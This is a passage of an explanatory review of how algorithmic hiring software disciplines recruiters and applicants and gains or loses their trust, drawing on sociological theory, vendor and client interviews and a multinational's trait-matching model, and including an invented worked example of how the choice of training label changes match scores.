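# Algorithmic hiring systems and how they discipline and earn or lose the trust of recruiters and applicants: evidence from qualitative sociology

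## How hiring is automated, and what sociologists mean by discipline and trust

An algorithmic hiring system is software that finds, screens, scores, ranks or interviews job candidates. Some apply fixed rules, such as a filter that rejects anyone without a nursing licence. Others use a model trained on past data, such as records of people an employer has hired. These systems date back to the mid-1990s, when job boards such as Monster and CareerBuilder began to move newspaper job advertisements online. They now include generative AI, models such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or speech on request. Many employers buy or license the software from outside companies, called vendors.

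Sociologists became interested in hiring software because it changes relations between people. A recruiter who used to read résumés alone may have to explain to a manager why they didn't call the candidate the software ranked first. An applicant may never find out whether anyone read the application. Much of the research is about discipline and trust. Discipline is power that works by observing people, comparing them with a norm and leading them to correct themselves. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another person, organisation or system because one expects it to act well.

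### One application, stage by stage

Recruiters speak of a hiring funnel, in which candidates drop out at each stage: job design, sourcing, screening, interview and offer. Suppose a hospital group needs a payroll clerk. A manager and a recruiter decide what the job requires, and generative AI may draft the advertisement from their notes. The manager and recruiter can edit the draft, but job seekers see only the published version, which aggregator sites such as Indeed may copy from one job board to another.

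Sourcing means searching for and contacting people who may not have applied, usually on LinkedIn. McDonald, Damarin and Membrez-Weiler (2022), in *Organizational perspectives on digital labor market intermediaries*, describe a subscription that lets recruiters view strangers' profiles and write to them directly. By 2016, recruiters could also give LinkedIn's software a few ideal candidates, such as current members of the team, and get back a ranked list of similar people. Only the recruiter sees this list, so people ranked too low to be contacted do not learn that a search took place.

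Our payroll clerk, though, applies through the hospital's website and fills in a form with fixed fields. The form makes applicants comparable but limits what they can say about themselves. Software then parses the résumé, splitting the text into employers, dates, degrees and skills, and stores these in an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to receive, filter and follow applications. The recruiter can search this database by keyword, but as McDonald and colleagues point out, a search may miss a qualified person who used a different word for the same skill. They wrote before recruiters had generative AI. Newer tools can compare a whole résumé with the job description and return a match score, so the exact word may matter less, but the recruiter may also find it harder to tell why one candidate ranked above another.

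At this point the recruiter typically has a sorted list, the hiring manager will get a shortlist, and the applicant has an automatic thank-you message. If the employer has set a rule that rejects certain answers outright, a human may never look at the application.

Candidates who are still being considered may get a link to a one-way video interview, in which they record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Software may transcribe, score or summarise the answers, and a busy manager may read the summary instead of watching the recording. Before the offer, an outside company may check criminal and credit records and report to the human resources department.

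Each of these tools creates some of the demand for the next. McDonald and colleagues write that online job boards make it so easy to apply that recruiters receive more applications than they can read, and that many employers respond by buying more software to sort them.

### How many employers use these tools

SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting, the most common area. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Typical uses were routine, such as parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and placing advertisements. Of the respondents, 56% said their organisations did not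 formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

These are the best recent figures from an organization that does not sell hiring software, but they are rough. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, and its report gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The 27% is also a share of employers. The largest employers adopt AI most often and presumably receive the most applications, so a job seeker's chance of encountering such a tool is probably higher than 27%. Some respondents may also not think of their firm's old keyword filter as AI, although this report counts such filters as algorithmic hiring systems.

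Other polls report far higher use of AI. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells résumé services. Part of the gap may come from who answered. A manager who pastes a job description into a chatbot can truthfully claim to use AI in hiring, even if a colleague in human resources correctly reports that the organisation has adopted none.

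### Discipline

This concept of discipline comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) traced how European armies, schools, hospitals and workshops learned to manage large numbers of people with little open force. He attributed their success to three simple instruments: hierarchical observation, normalising judgment, and the examination, which combines the first two.

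Observation depends on buildings and on chains of supervisors. At the École Militaire in Paris, each group of ten pupils slept with an officer on either side, and the architect's instructions called for windows in the corridor walls of their rooms. In the large factories, clerks and foremen monitored the workers' skill, promptness and zeal as well as the goods they made. Foucault calls these watchers "supervisors, perpetually supervised", a phrase that also fits recruiters who use an applicant tracking system fairly well. Recruiters follow candidates through the database, and a head of recruitment can use it to see how long each recruiter takes and whom each one rejects.

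Normalising judgment means comparing each person with a norm, ranking people by their distance from it, and rewarding or penalising them according to rank. The École Militaire sorted its pupils into classes from "very good" to "bad", gave each class a different epaulette, and moved boys up or down according to reports on their conduct. Foucault contrasts this with the law, under which a court decides whether an act broke a rule. Normalising judgment measures how far a person falls short of the norm, and the usual penalty is more practice to close the gap. A match score is a normalising judgment because it rates a candidate, say at 62 out of 100, without any rule having been broken.

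In the examination, those who hold power stay out of sight while the people under them must show themselves. The examination also produces a file on each person, who becomes a "case" that others can describe, measure and compare. Eighteenth-century hospitals kept registers in which every patient's entry could change the averages that doctors could then use to judge other patients. An employer who trains a model on past applicants similarly uses their records to judge new ones. Foucault named "the hiring of labour" among the fields into which the examination had spread.

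Foucault's idea of discipline is difficult to apply to hiring because hiring selects people, whereas he wrote that the chief function of disciplinary power is to train them. He added, though, that it may train them in order to select all the more. The pupil with the wrong epaulette knew his rank, stayed at the school and could work his way up, but the rejected payroll clerk gets a form letter and usually learns neither the score nor the norm. Screening alone is therefore not yet discipline in Foucault's sense. It becomes discipline if applicants start to correct themselves in advance, by rewriting their résumés or changing how they speak to suit what they believe the software rewards. Researchers have to question and observe applicants to find out whether they do this. Recruiters fit the concept more easily, because they stay in the organisation, work under observation every day and have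 time to adjust.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, use "discipline" more narrowly than Foucault. They reviewed research from many fields on how employers control workers with algorithms, and took their framework from Richard Edwards's 1979 work on the workplace as "contested terrain". In this framework, employers direct workers (specify what to do, in what order and how accurately), evaluate them, and discipline them, which here means only punishing and rewarding them. Foucault's term would cover all three activities. Kellogg and colleagues find two mechanisms for each activity. The examples below come from their review.

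| What the employer does | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directs | Recommending | A telecommunications company gave its salespeople machine-learning recommendations about customers |
| Directs | Restricting | Food-delivery platforms showed drivers only some of the available shifts and orders |
| Evaluates | Recording | A warehouse company used handheld scanners to log lateness and searches in the wrong bin |
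| Evaluates | Rating | A company gave each contractor a single score that drew on ratings by managers, peers and clients |
| Disciplines | Replacing | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers whose passenger ratings fell too low |
| Disciplines | Rewarding | An employer ran a basketball-themed game that rewarded salespeople for closing deals |

Kellogg and colleagues classify hiring software under "replacing". An employer that can screen applicants quickly can also replace its staff quickly, and staff who know that applicants could soon replace them have a reason to comply. Most of the table also applies to recruiters, since they are workers too. A ranked list recommends candidates to them, a compulsory field restricts how they work, and the database records what they do.

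The review also discusses resistance more than Foucault's chapter does. The salespeople at the telecommunications company could not see what the recommendations were based on, and the recommendations often contradicted their own judgment of which customers would buy. Because they were paid partly on commission, they only pretended to follow the recommendations. The company eventually fired many of them. A recruiter who doubts a ranking faces a similar but milder choice between following it and only appearing to.

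### Trust in people, systems and numbers

An employer who hires on a friend's recommendation trusts a person, while one who relies on a diploma trusts universities, examiners and accreditors, nearly all of them strangers. Bodó (2021), in *Mediated trust*, takes up this distinction from the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens. In small groups, trust grows out of habit, memory and reputation. According to Bodó, Luhmann argues that modern societies also need trust between strangers at a distance and build elaborate institutions to produce it. Giddens writes about abstract systems, of which money is the standard example. A shopkeeper can accept a card payment without knowing anything about the customer because the shopkeeper relies on the banks.

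These systems depend largely on organised distrust. Inspectors, courts, insurers and professional bodies exist to catch and repair failures, so a patient can rely on a surgeon without having to judge the surgeon's character. Bodó argues that such safeguards often don't cover digital technologies, and concludes that outsiders, at best, cannot establish whether these technologies deserve trust. Bodó wrote this before New York City and the European Union adopted rules specifically for hiring software, and how much difference those rules have made remains an open question.

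Bodó also distinguishes relying on someone from trusting them. People often have to rely on someone whose trustworthiness they doubt, and then they look for ways to limit the damage. A job seeker who uploads a résumé to an automated portal may be in this position, so the upload shows that they need work but not whether they trust the portal.

Relying on numbers is a special case of trust at a distance. The historian Theodore Porter explains the spread of numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995; restated in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, 1996). He argues that strict quantitative rules are more often a sign of experts' weakness than of their power. Experts whom outsiders trust can use their own judgment, but those who face suspicion give up some of it and bind themselves to rules that anyone can check.

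Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which helped invent cost-benefit analysis. From 1936 the law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways disliked public dams and canals, so they sent representatives to Congress to attack the figures. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods to calculate the benefits of the same Californian dam and got contradictory answers. Their fight lasted more than a decade. Quarrels like this one led to uniform methods, and the agencies lost some of their autonomy as a result. Experts did not always welcome the change. Porter says in Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number* that professionals left to themselves would use their expertise flexibly and make exceptions where that seemed necessary.

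The case closest to hiring is a short passage on schools. Standardised mental tests strengthened principals and administrators against teachers, who had until then judged their own pupils. The tests also calmed parents who suspected that their child deserved to move up faster. In hiring, one tool can likewise discipline a recruiter and reassure an outsider, such as a rejected applicant, a judge or a distant head office. A score leaves the recruiter less room to favour a friend or follow a hunch, so an outsider has less reason to suspect favouritism. Porter explicitly links this to Foucault, describing the culture of objectivity as "a kind of Foucaultian world, in which everybody watches and everybody is watched".

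One important difference is that the railways could make the Corps explain its sampling methods and interest-rate assumptions, while a rejected applicant can rarely get such an explanation of a vendor's model, which the vendor guards as a trade secret. An outsider who is reassured by the model's score is trusting the vendor, or perhaps trusting the score just because it is a number. Even following open rules involves some hidden judgment, as Porter says of accountants, and in hiring somebody still had to decide what makes a good payroll clerk.

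Writers on these subjects often use the word "regime", but in different senses. Foucault writes of a disciplinary regime. Kellogg and colleagues write of regimes of control, meaning successive ways of running a workplace, first through the assembly line, then the rulebook, then the algorithm. Other sociologists study regimes of justification or inequality regimes. Here a regime is a settled arrangement of tools, rules, routines and justifications that makes some conduct expected and other conduct suspect. Most field studies of hiring software address narrower questions about a single company, occupation or law. Reading them together as evidence of regimes of discipline and trust is an interpretation, which a reader could reject while accepting all of their findings.

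### How researchers study software they cannot open

Researchers call a system opaque when the people it affects cannot see how it reaches its results. *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020), which builds on work by Jenna Burrell, gives four reasons for opacity. Companies keep their code secret. Most people could not read the code if they had it. Machine-learning models classify in ways that even specialists cannot follow. Some systems are so large that their programmers may be unable to find the part responsible for a given decision; Google's services, for example, run on more than two billion lines of code.

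One response is the audit, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications, or feed test cases to a program, and compare the results. Audits are good at detecting discrimination, but they reveal little about how people built the tool or what staff do with its output. Cultural and historical critics place software within longer histories of racism, surveillance and market competition, though Christin cautions that this work often overlooks local practice. Ethnographers go where people build or use the software, watch them and ask questions. Christin suggests three strategies for ethnographers.

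*Refraction* means studying what changes when a workplace adopts an algorithm, much as a physicist studies how light changes when it passes from air into water. Christin did this in American and French newsrooms that had installed software for counting readers. Whether journalists dismissed the counts as "vanity metrics" or welcomed them as a kind of democratic feedback depended on the organisation. A researcher in a recruitment department can likewise observe who gains and who loses when the department adopts a ranking algorithm, without seeing the code.

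In a *comparison* of predictive software in police departments and criminal courts, Sarah Brayne and Christin found that staff in both places feared surveillance by their managers and the loss of their skills. But police departments, with their strict hierarchies, enforced the use of the tools more firmly than the courts did.

In *triangulation*, researchers use the algorithm in their fieldwork. For a study of YouTube channels that cover celebrity quarrels, Christin and Rebecca Lewis used the platforms' recommendations to find people to interview. Someone studying recruitment could open an account on a job platform and note which vacancies it recommends and how these change as the profile changes.

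This research depends on access, which technology companies seldom grant. Firms that let a sociologist in may be those with the least to hide or those proudest of their software. Who the researcher is also matters, as Christin notes, because two ethnographers of different age, class or race will not gain the same access to a group or collect the same data.

Ethnographers usually look for people who differ in relevant ways, and stop when new conversations repeat earlier ones. Their interviews and observations can show the range of things recruiters do with a ranking, how one step leads to the next, and what the people involved think they are doing. Even with good access, they cannot show how common each practice is. If twelve of thirty recruiters in a study say they ignore the ranking, it doesn't follow that about 40% of all recruiters do. Such a study also cannot establish a tool's average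 effect, for example whether it raises or lowers the share of women hired, because that requires a comparison with similar hiring done without the tool. People also describe their own conduct selectively in interviews, so a few weeks of observing recruiters at work may reveal things that none of them would mention.

Surveys can obscure differences in how recruiters use rankings. SHRM's 27% figure counts organisations whose recruiters follow every ranking together with those whose recruiters have stopped looking at them.

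## What the sellers of hiring software promise

Sellers of hiring software must persuade employers that their present way of hiring works badly and that software would do better. For *Regimes of justification in the datafied workplace*, Dencik and Stevens (2021) interviewed executives of eight vendors about both points between September 2019 and June 2020, for about an hour each. They chose prominent firms whose tools employers used in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, reached them through existing contacts, and identified them only by letter. The executives were not yet selling generative AI. Their tools typically drew on social media, employers' own data, or online games and tests.

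### Mis-hiring and "fit"

The executives complained most about mis-hires, which Company A defined as "incorrect fit". They blamed poor information, saying that résumés go stale quickly and that interviewers have to judge strangers at a first meeting. They also said a low questionnaire score may only show that the person is bad at questionnaires. Company C's executive added that job experience predicts success poorly, and described "weaning" clients off hiring by job title so that they look for qualities such as persistence instead.

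The sellers promised that their software would find what recruiters had missed and applicants perhaps didn't know about themselves. Company E looked for "unconscious patterns" in people's language. Company F promised to "reveal the biological building blocks of human performance". The measurements sound more modest. Company E mentioned reaction time, working memory and the ability to correct a mistake just in time. Measuring these is very different from predicting how well someone will do a job such as running a payroll, and Dencik and Stevens did not set out to check whether the tools could predict that.

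They found that the executives rarely said concretely what "fit" meant. The executives sometimes associated the word with productive use of the recruiter's time and sometimes with a better experience for the candidate. In practice it came to mean a match between a job and someone's personality and cognitive profile, with less weight on qualifications and experience. This matters for discipline because applicants have no obvious way to acquire "fit", whereas they can take a course to get a missing bookkeeping certificate.

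### Hiring as a test

Dencik and Stevens interpret these sales arguments with a theory from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, who argue in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* that profit alone cannot keep people committed to capitalism. Some people get much better positions than others, and those who lose out will want to know why. Boltanski and Chiapello use "test" to mean a procedure that assigns people to unequal positions by a standard that the participants can accept as just. Recruitment is one of their main examples.

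Critics can attack a test by showing that it rewards the wrong thing. Those who depend on the test may then repair it, or they may quietly move the selection to a new procedure that the criticism doesn't cover. Boltanski and Chiapello call this second response displacement. Over time the new procedure develops its own vocabulary and its own idea of the common good. Dencik and Stevens call such a set of shared convictions a regime of justification, which defines what counts as a fair reason for giving someone a job.

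The recent history of hiring fits this sequence fairly well. Firms once filled about 90% of their vacancies by promoting or moving their own staff, but now they mostly hire outsiders. As applications multiplied, many employers used crude filters such as a degree from an elite university, which predicted performance poorly and had discriminatory results. Vendors could then offer to measure applicants' traits instead of relying on the discredited résumé. They blamed bias on recruiters' flawed judgment and lack of information, so more data looked like the solution. By buying the tool, an employer could show that it had acted against discrimination without changing anything else about the organisation.

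With this argument, sellers ask employers to distrust their own recruiters, and Porter would expect such distrust to make employers rely more on numbers. Yet the executives did not ask for complete trust in software either. Company F's executive did not believe that any algorithm had "zero comma zero prejudice". Company D's executive knew of no organisation that could prove its past hiring was free of bias, and therefore wanted people to stay involved. Company E's executive said of the firm's recommendation system, "It's not the boss". Keeping a person involved also helps companies comply with European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. But it returns the final decision to the recruiter whose bias was a reason for buying the software.

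The interviews are good evidence of how eight firms presented themselves. The theory of tests is an interpretation that eight interviews can illustrate but hardly prove. Even if vendors simply use whatever arguments sell, those arguments give some idea of what employers need to be able to tell applicants, courts and their own staff.

### What the platforms let employers do

Vendors were making similar promises well before they had machine learning to sell. For a case study of the 1990s and early 2000s in *Platforms at Work*, Ajunwa and Greene (2019) collected 135 trade, press and corporate texts about automated hiring platforms, the online systems employers use to take and process applications. They combined critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes an arrangement seem natural or desirable, with a critique of affordances, the actions a design makes possible for its users.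 The promises they found were loss prevention, less bias, faster hiring and better staff retention.

Ajunwa and Greene distinguish these promises from what the platforms actually offered management. They list five affordances:

1. Structured data fields, which capture information in a form that the organisation can easily move around.
2. Greater legibility, because managers can follow people's activity through data from inside and outside the workplace.
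3. Information asymmetry, in which management knows more than workers do.
4. An "ecosystem" design, on which developers can build small applications for particular purposes.
5. Standard management techniques, which different workplaces can share.

The list includes no benefits for applicants. UMD iSchool (2019), the University of Maryland's college of information studies, published an excerpt in which Ajunwa and Greene describe applying for a job at Target, the American retailer. Applicants spent hours entering their work history and availability, agreeing to background checks, and taking personality and skills assessments. Equifax, the credit reporting company, had designed the system, which sorted applicants by Target's criteria. The form allowed 32 characters to describe each past job, just enough for our payroll clerk to write "processed payroll for 400 nurses".

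Applicants must use the platform as it stands or lose the chance of the job, an arrangement Ajunwa and Greene call "platform authoritarianism." The term is strong, since people can apply elsewhere, though that helps less if the next employer uses a similar form.

They conclude that the platforms encourage managers to see workers as "fungible human capital", interchangeable units that can move easily between tasks and employers. This view is compatible with the later promise to discover each person's hidden potential, because to compare a nurse with a shop assistant for the same vacancy, a vendor has to break both down into traits that everyone has in some amount. The more thoroughly the software does this, the more standardized the "raw talent" it finds. The texts and the form are evidence of what vendors advertised and what a platform allowed, but not of what managers did with the data or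 whether staff stayed longer.

### What the buyers want

Dencik and Stevens heard only from sellers, but Sartori and Collett (2025) also spoke to buyers for *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality in the design and use of AI*. Between March and May 2023, they interviewed 17 people at seven vendors and five client firms in Italy. They approached 48 Italian companies to find these 12, and none of the 20 vendors they contacted in the United States and Britain replied. Sartori and Collett describe the answers as three "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for shared visions of a future that technology will bring about. They named each one after an interviewee's metaphor.

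The *third eye* is the belief that software judges more fairly than a recruiter does. Vendors justified it by saying that their tools could hide names, ages and photographs, and could score soft skills such as confidence instead of education, which depends on social class. One vendor had applicants rate themselves from 1 to 10 on about 30 soft skills, and its chief executive said bias could not arise "because we only provide skills". A client even claimed that "the machine cannot discriminate because it has not been told to discriminate". Sartori and Collett reply that confidence and vocabulary also depend on upbringing and schooling. Self-ratings seem especially prone to this problem, since someone brought up to be modest will presumably rate themselves lower than an equally able person who was not.

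The *river* is the belief that the technology will keep coming whatever anyone does, so firms had better keep up. One client bought its hiring tool for speed because it hired many salespeople. When Sartori and Collett asked how the firm made sure the system did not perpetuate inequality, its chief executive answered, "We have actually not honestly asked ourselves this question".

The *car bonnet* stands for not knowing what goes on inside the software. The head of one video-analysis firm could not say what kind of machine learning the product used, and explained that an outside company had developed part of it. Another vendor's chief executive first said that the tool analysed only the transcript, so an accent or a stutter made no difference. When pressed, the executive conceded that "in truth, we do an emotional analysis from the audio". A client who trusts such a vendor relies on the vendor,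 who relies on engineers, who may rely on a supplier. Bodó's point about missing safeguards applies to each of these relationships.

Admissions like these are the study's best evidence, because they go against the speakers' interests. The evidence for the metaphors is weaker. Sartori and Collett say that each came up explicitly in at least one interview, and that they heard it implied in the others. They had no data on who got hired, so they inferred from the firms' priorities that the tools are likely to perpetuate inequality.

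Clients rarely gave fairness as a reason for buying. This complicates Dencik and Stevens's account but does not refute it, since an employer may buy software to save time and still need to appeal to fairness to defend the purchase.

### The claim that software removes bias

The vendors' case is strongest when their software is compared with real recruiters, who are known to discriminate. Dencik and Stevens cite American and European field experiments in which minority applicants received significantly fewer positive responses than identically qualified white applicants. They also cite a 2017 analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues that combined many such experiments and found no change in racial discrimination over time.

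Software makers can also test a model on tens of thousands of cases and adjust it before it assesses any applicants, which no employer could do with a recruiter. Company B ran each new model on a reference set of that size, made up of people whose demographic groups it knew, and checked whether the model treated the groups differently. The company checked again before sending recommendations to the client.

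If the tests are sound, this supports the modest claim that a well-tested tool can be less biased than the recruiters it assists. Sellers often claim more in their marketing. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied what three sellers of video-interview tools, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, said about bias, diversity, race and gender on their websites and in their white papers. Retorio, for example, described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color".

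This kind of blindness is hard to achieve because deleting a label leaves the information associated with it. The standard example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Kelan (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic inclusion* that the tool learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and filtered out résumés that mentioned women, for instance in a degree in women's studies. Drage and Mackereth go further. They regard race and gender as systems of power that affect how people see one another, so no one can remove them from a file as they could a date of birth. On this view, whether an employer finds a voice confident depends on who is speaking and who is listening.

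Blindness also makes fairness difficult to check, because testing whether a tool treats groups equally requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, an American law review article, calls this a double bind, since applicants must disclose private information and agree to let the company keep it before anyone can audit the results. Kelan adds that the technical remedy for unequal results is often to build protected characteristics such as race into the model, but anti-discrimination law in many countries forbids employers to use them. Testing on a separate reference set, as Company B did at first, avoids part of the problem, but only if the applicants resemble the people in the set.

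Some tools responded to things unrelated to the job. Drage and Mackereth report a 2021 test of Retorio's video tool by journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting. Glasses lowered an actor's score for conscientiousness, and a bookshelf in the background raised another test subject's. Drage and Mackereth acknowledge that the test did not show racial bias. They also chose their three companies partly because the press had already exposed weaknesses in the products, so the three may be worse than average. By then, HireVue had stopped using AI to analyse video after an external audit and was analysing keywords instead.

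Drage and Mackereth object that these tools help produce the "ideal candidate" that vendors claim they find. An employer can tell the vendor which traits its good employees have, and the tool then looks for those traits. The people it selects can in turn become the next examples of good employees. Drage and Mackereth quote the media scholar Wendy Chun, who says that in such models "truth equals repetition", meaning that a model trained on past decisions counts as accurate when it repeats them.

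Applicants also change their behaviour. Some universities had begun to coach students for AI interviews, so students were learning to perform for tools sold as able to see through performance to the authentic person. If many applicants adapt in this way, it is discipline in Foucault's sense. Drage and Mackereth rely on press reports here and did not interview applicants. Candidates rehearsed for human interviewers long before hiring software existed, but one popular tool can spread the same norm across many employers at once.

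In a more radical version of the argument, the tool partly creates the traits it measures. This version draws on the philosopher Judith Butler's theory that people produce gender by repeatedly acting out social norms. The argument is theoretical, and no study of marketing texts could confirm or refute it.

Kelan accepts that hiring software can amplify bias, but argues that people can also design it for inclusion, because society shapes technology as well as being shaped by it. An employer normally learns how well its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so a model that wrongly rejects good candidates can keep repeating the mistake. Kelan suggests hiring some "wildcards", candidates with low fit scores, and using their performance to improve the model.

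Kelan also wants employers to begin with job analysis, a systematic study of the skills and knowledge a job requires. They should then check that a tool's scores predict performance, that the test covers the actual work, and that it measures the qualities it is meant to measure. Human resources staff could rank a sample of résumés independently and compare their ranking with the software's.

Some vendors already ran their own checks. Pymetrics built an auditing tool, and HireVue measured whether its results were even across demographic groups. Applied, another vendor, tested for gender and ethnicity but left out disability and social class.

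Kelan argues that inclusive design is possible, but the article reviews other people's research, ends with open questions, and gives no example of an employer that has achieved it. Commercial incentives may also hinder inclusive design, because a vendor that has promised to prevent mis-hires will find it awkward to recommend hiring people with low scores.

### Whether AI hides inequality

Even the word "bias" is in dispute, because it suggests a correctable error. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) traced how different disciplines use the word. They found 389 publications and mapped the 212 that dealt centrally with AI, hiring and inequality. They then read 97 works closely, 57 from the mapped set and 40 from outside it.

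Hughes and colleagues found that computer scientists mostly look for bias in data and algorithms, where they hope to measure and reduce it. Management scholars tend to see bias as a weakness of human judgment that AI could help with. Social scientists usually treat inequality as part of how organisations and societies work, and legal scholars disagree about whether existing law can deal with it. Computing terms such as "debiasing" have spread to the other fields. Computer scientists have borrowed the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. According to Hughes and colleagues, computer scientists often treat this rule of thumb as the definition of fairness.

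The findings so far rest on evidence, although the team searched only publications in English and did not formally grade their quality. Hughes and colleagues then add a theory based on the work of the sociologist Joan Acker, who in 2006 described organisations as having "inequality regimes", connected practices and meanings that maintain inequalities of class, gender and race. Acker observed that people have successfully challenged such inequalities when the inequalities were highly visible and had little legitimacy. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI makes inequalities in hiring less visible and makes them seem more legitimate.

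Hughes and colleagues describe an "algorithmically-mediated inequality regime", in which hiring software makes inequality less visible and more legitimate. Inequality is less visible because decisions pass through software that few people can examine. It seems more legitimate because employers present the software as necessary to handle the flood of applications. In making that argument, employers blame job seekers for applying so often, although employers benefit from the larger pool.

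The theory is plausible, but the review does not measure whether inequality was easier to see before. Discrimination by recruiters was already hard to detect. Philip Oreopoulos used six thousand résumés to study it in one of the experiments that Dencik and Stevens cite. Software might even be easier to examine than a recruiter's mind, if outsiders can get access to it.

The claim about legitimacy is weaker. Hughes and colleagues call it "unchallenged" at one point, but they also report that applicants prefer human interviewers and that scholars and lawmakers disagree over regulation. They state that they already regarded inequality as structural when they came to the literature, so it is less surprising that they found technical work too narrow. Vendors and employers may well present the new test as fair, but Dencik and Stevens leave open whether anyone else in the hiring process accepts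 it.

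## A multinational that built a model to choose its recruits

Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman observed a multinational in Europe, which they call MultiCo, as it replaced its standard online hiring tests with software from a vendor they call NeuroYou. For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), they observed seven months of disputes over what made the new process fair. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021) covers two years and focuses on the developers. Van den Broek's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), draws on three years with the vendor and its main client, and *Is There Fairness in AI?* (2025) returns to fairness.

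MultiCo sold consumer goods, employed almost 200,000 people and took in more than $50 billion a year. Each year more than 10,000 people applied for 100 places on its European graduate trainee programmes, far too many to interview. The human resources (HR) team also worried that the managers who assessed candidates favoured people they liked.

HR already had ways of dealing with this. Its staff removed résumés at selection events so that managers would assess candidates "blind", and they ran training on unconscious bias. They also challenged managers who rejected someone for poor "cultural fit" but couldn't explain what they meant. Managers joked about the "bias-police" but mostly cooperated. One admitted to colleagues that he had immediately dismissed a candidate because of how the man walked and spoke, and he invited them to disagree.

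Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that before the software arrived, people at MultiCo agreed that fairness meant keeping personal bias out. But the researchers began observing for this paper in October 2018, after the launch, and the scenes they use to illustrate the earlier period come from field notes. Their evidence for the earlier agreement is therefore weaker than their evidence for the later arguments, which they watched as they happened.

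### Forty top performers

The HR team began to consider new technology in spring 2017, and that summer the HR director brought in a people analytics manager to work on the project. In the autumn the team tried NeuroYou's product, which assessed more than 150 skills and traits. The vendor said it could "eliminate bias".

The developers at first wanted to keep hiring experts "out the loop". *When the Machine Meets the Expert* explains that machine learning is appealing because it may discover things in data that experts have missed, whereas a model built on recruiters' opinions of good candidates might only repeat those opinions. But the model also had to be useful to the people doing the hiring, which was hard to achieve without drawing on what they knew.

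For the pilot, HR managers sent the assessments to more than 350 current trainee candidates and to 40 employees with high performance appraisal scores. Participants played games meant to measure skills and traits such as how well they switched between tasks, how assertive they were, and whether they could recognise facial expressions. They also recorded answers to questions, including one about their most significant achievement, and the software extracted data from their words, intonation and faces.

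HR managers were impressed to learn that assessors had tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers concluded that MultiCo was "not always assessing candidates on what actually makes them successful", and they brought up the finding at every final selection panel. Many senior managers were enthusiastic, and some wanted to play the games themselves.

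### How a model learns from a label

A company that wants to train this kind of model typically goes through four steps:

1. Current employees complete the assessment, which gives each of them a score on every trait.
2. Someone marks some of these employees as successful. This mark is called a label, and the model treats it as the truth.
3. The model looks for traits that separate the successful employees from the others.
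4. Applicants complete the same assessment, and the model scores them by how closely they resemble the successful group.

MultiCo's model gave each candidate a percentage for how closely their traits matched the top-performer profile. The score measured only this resemblance, though a 95% match is easy to misread as a 95% chance of success. The software HR had bought therefore calculated a kind of fit, even though HR had been stopping managers from rejecting people for an unexplained lack of "fit".

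The choice of label can determine who gets an interview. Suppose the hospital group that needs a payroll clerk trains a model on its four current clerks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Clerk | Assertiveness | Care with detail | Appraisal (out of 5) | Payslip errors last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 4.8 | 9 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 3.9 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 3.6 | 7 |

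If the hospital labels the two clerks with the best appraisals as successful, it picks A and B. They average 75 for assertiveness and 55 for care, which makes them more assertive but less careful than C and D. If it instead labels the two clerks with the fewest errors as successful, it picks B and C, who average 55 for assertiveness and 75 for care.

Two people apply. Noor scores 80 for assertiveness and 60 for care, while Jan scores 45 and 75. A simple match score is 100 minus the average gap between the applicant's scores and the profile's. Compared with the clerks who had good appraisals, Noor is 5 points away on each trait and gets 95, while Jan is 30 and 20 points away and gets 75. Compared with the clerks who made few errors, Noor gets 80 and Jan gets 95. If the hospital rejects everyone below 85, it will interview only Noor under the appraisal label and only Jan under the error label.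 Neither model has a programming mistake, and both use the same test results.

Real models use more people, more traits and more complicated arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose the label, and each choice has its problems. MultiCo chose appraisal scores, but these presumably came from managers, and HR distrusted managers' judgment of candidates. An employer could instead use its past hiring decisions, but the model may then repeat old prejudices, as Amazon's abandoned tool did. Good performance in one job is also an imperfect guide to the next. Trainee programmes presumably look for high potential, which *Promotion Decisions and the Adoption of Explicit Potential Assessment* distinguishes from high performance because a higher position requires partly different skills.

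Forty people is also a small group to learn from. With 150 traits, some will distinguish the top performers by luck. Even if no trait was related to performance, a conventional test at the 5% significance level would flag seven or eight of them on average. Developers can guard against this by withholding some employees' data from training and checking whether the model correctly identifies the successful ones among them. *Hiring Algorithms* does not report such a check.

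The comparison group may have been a problem too. The other participants in the pilot were trainee candidates, not employees who had performed badly. If the model learned what separated the 40 from these candidates, it may have picked up differences in age or experience that had little to do with talent.

### The experts return

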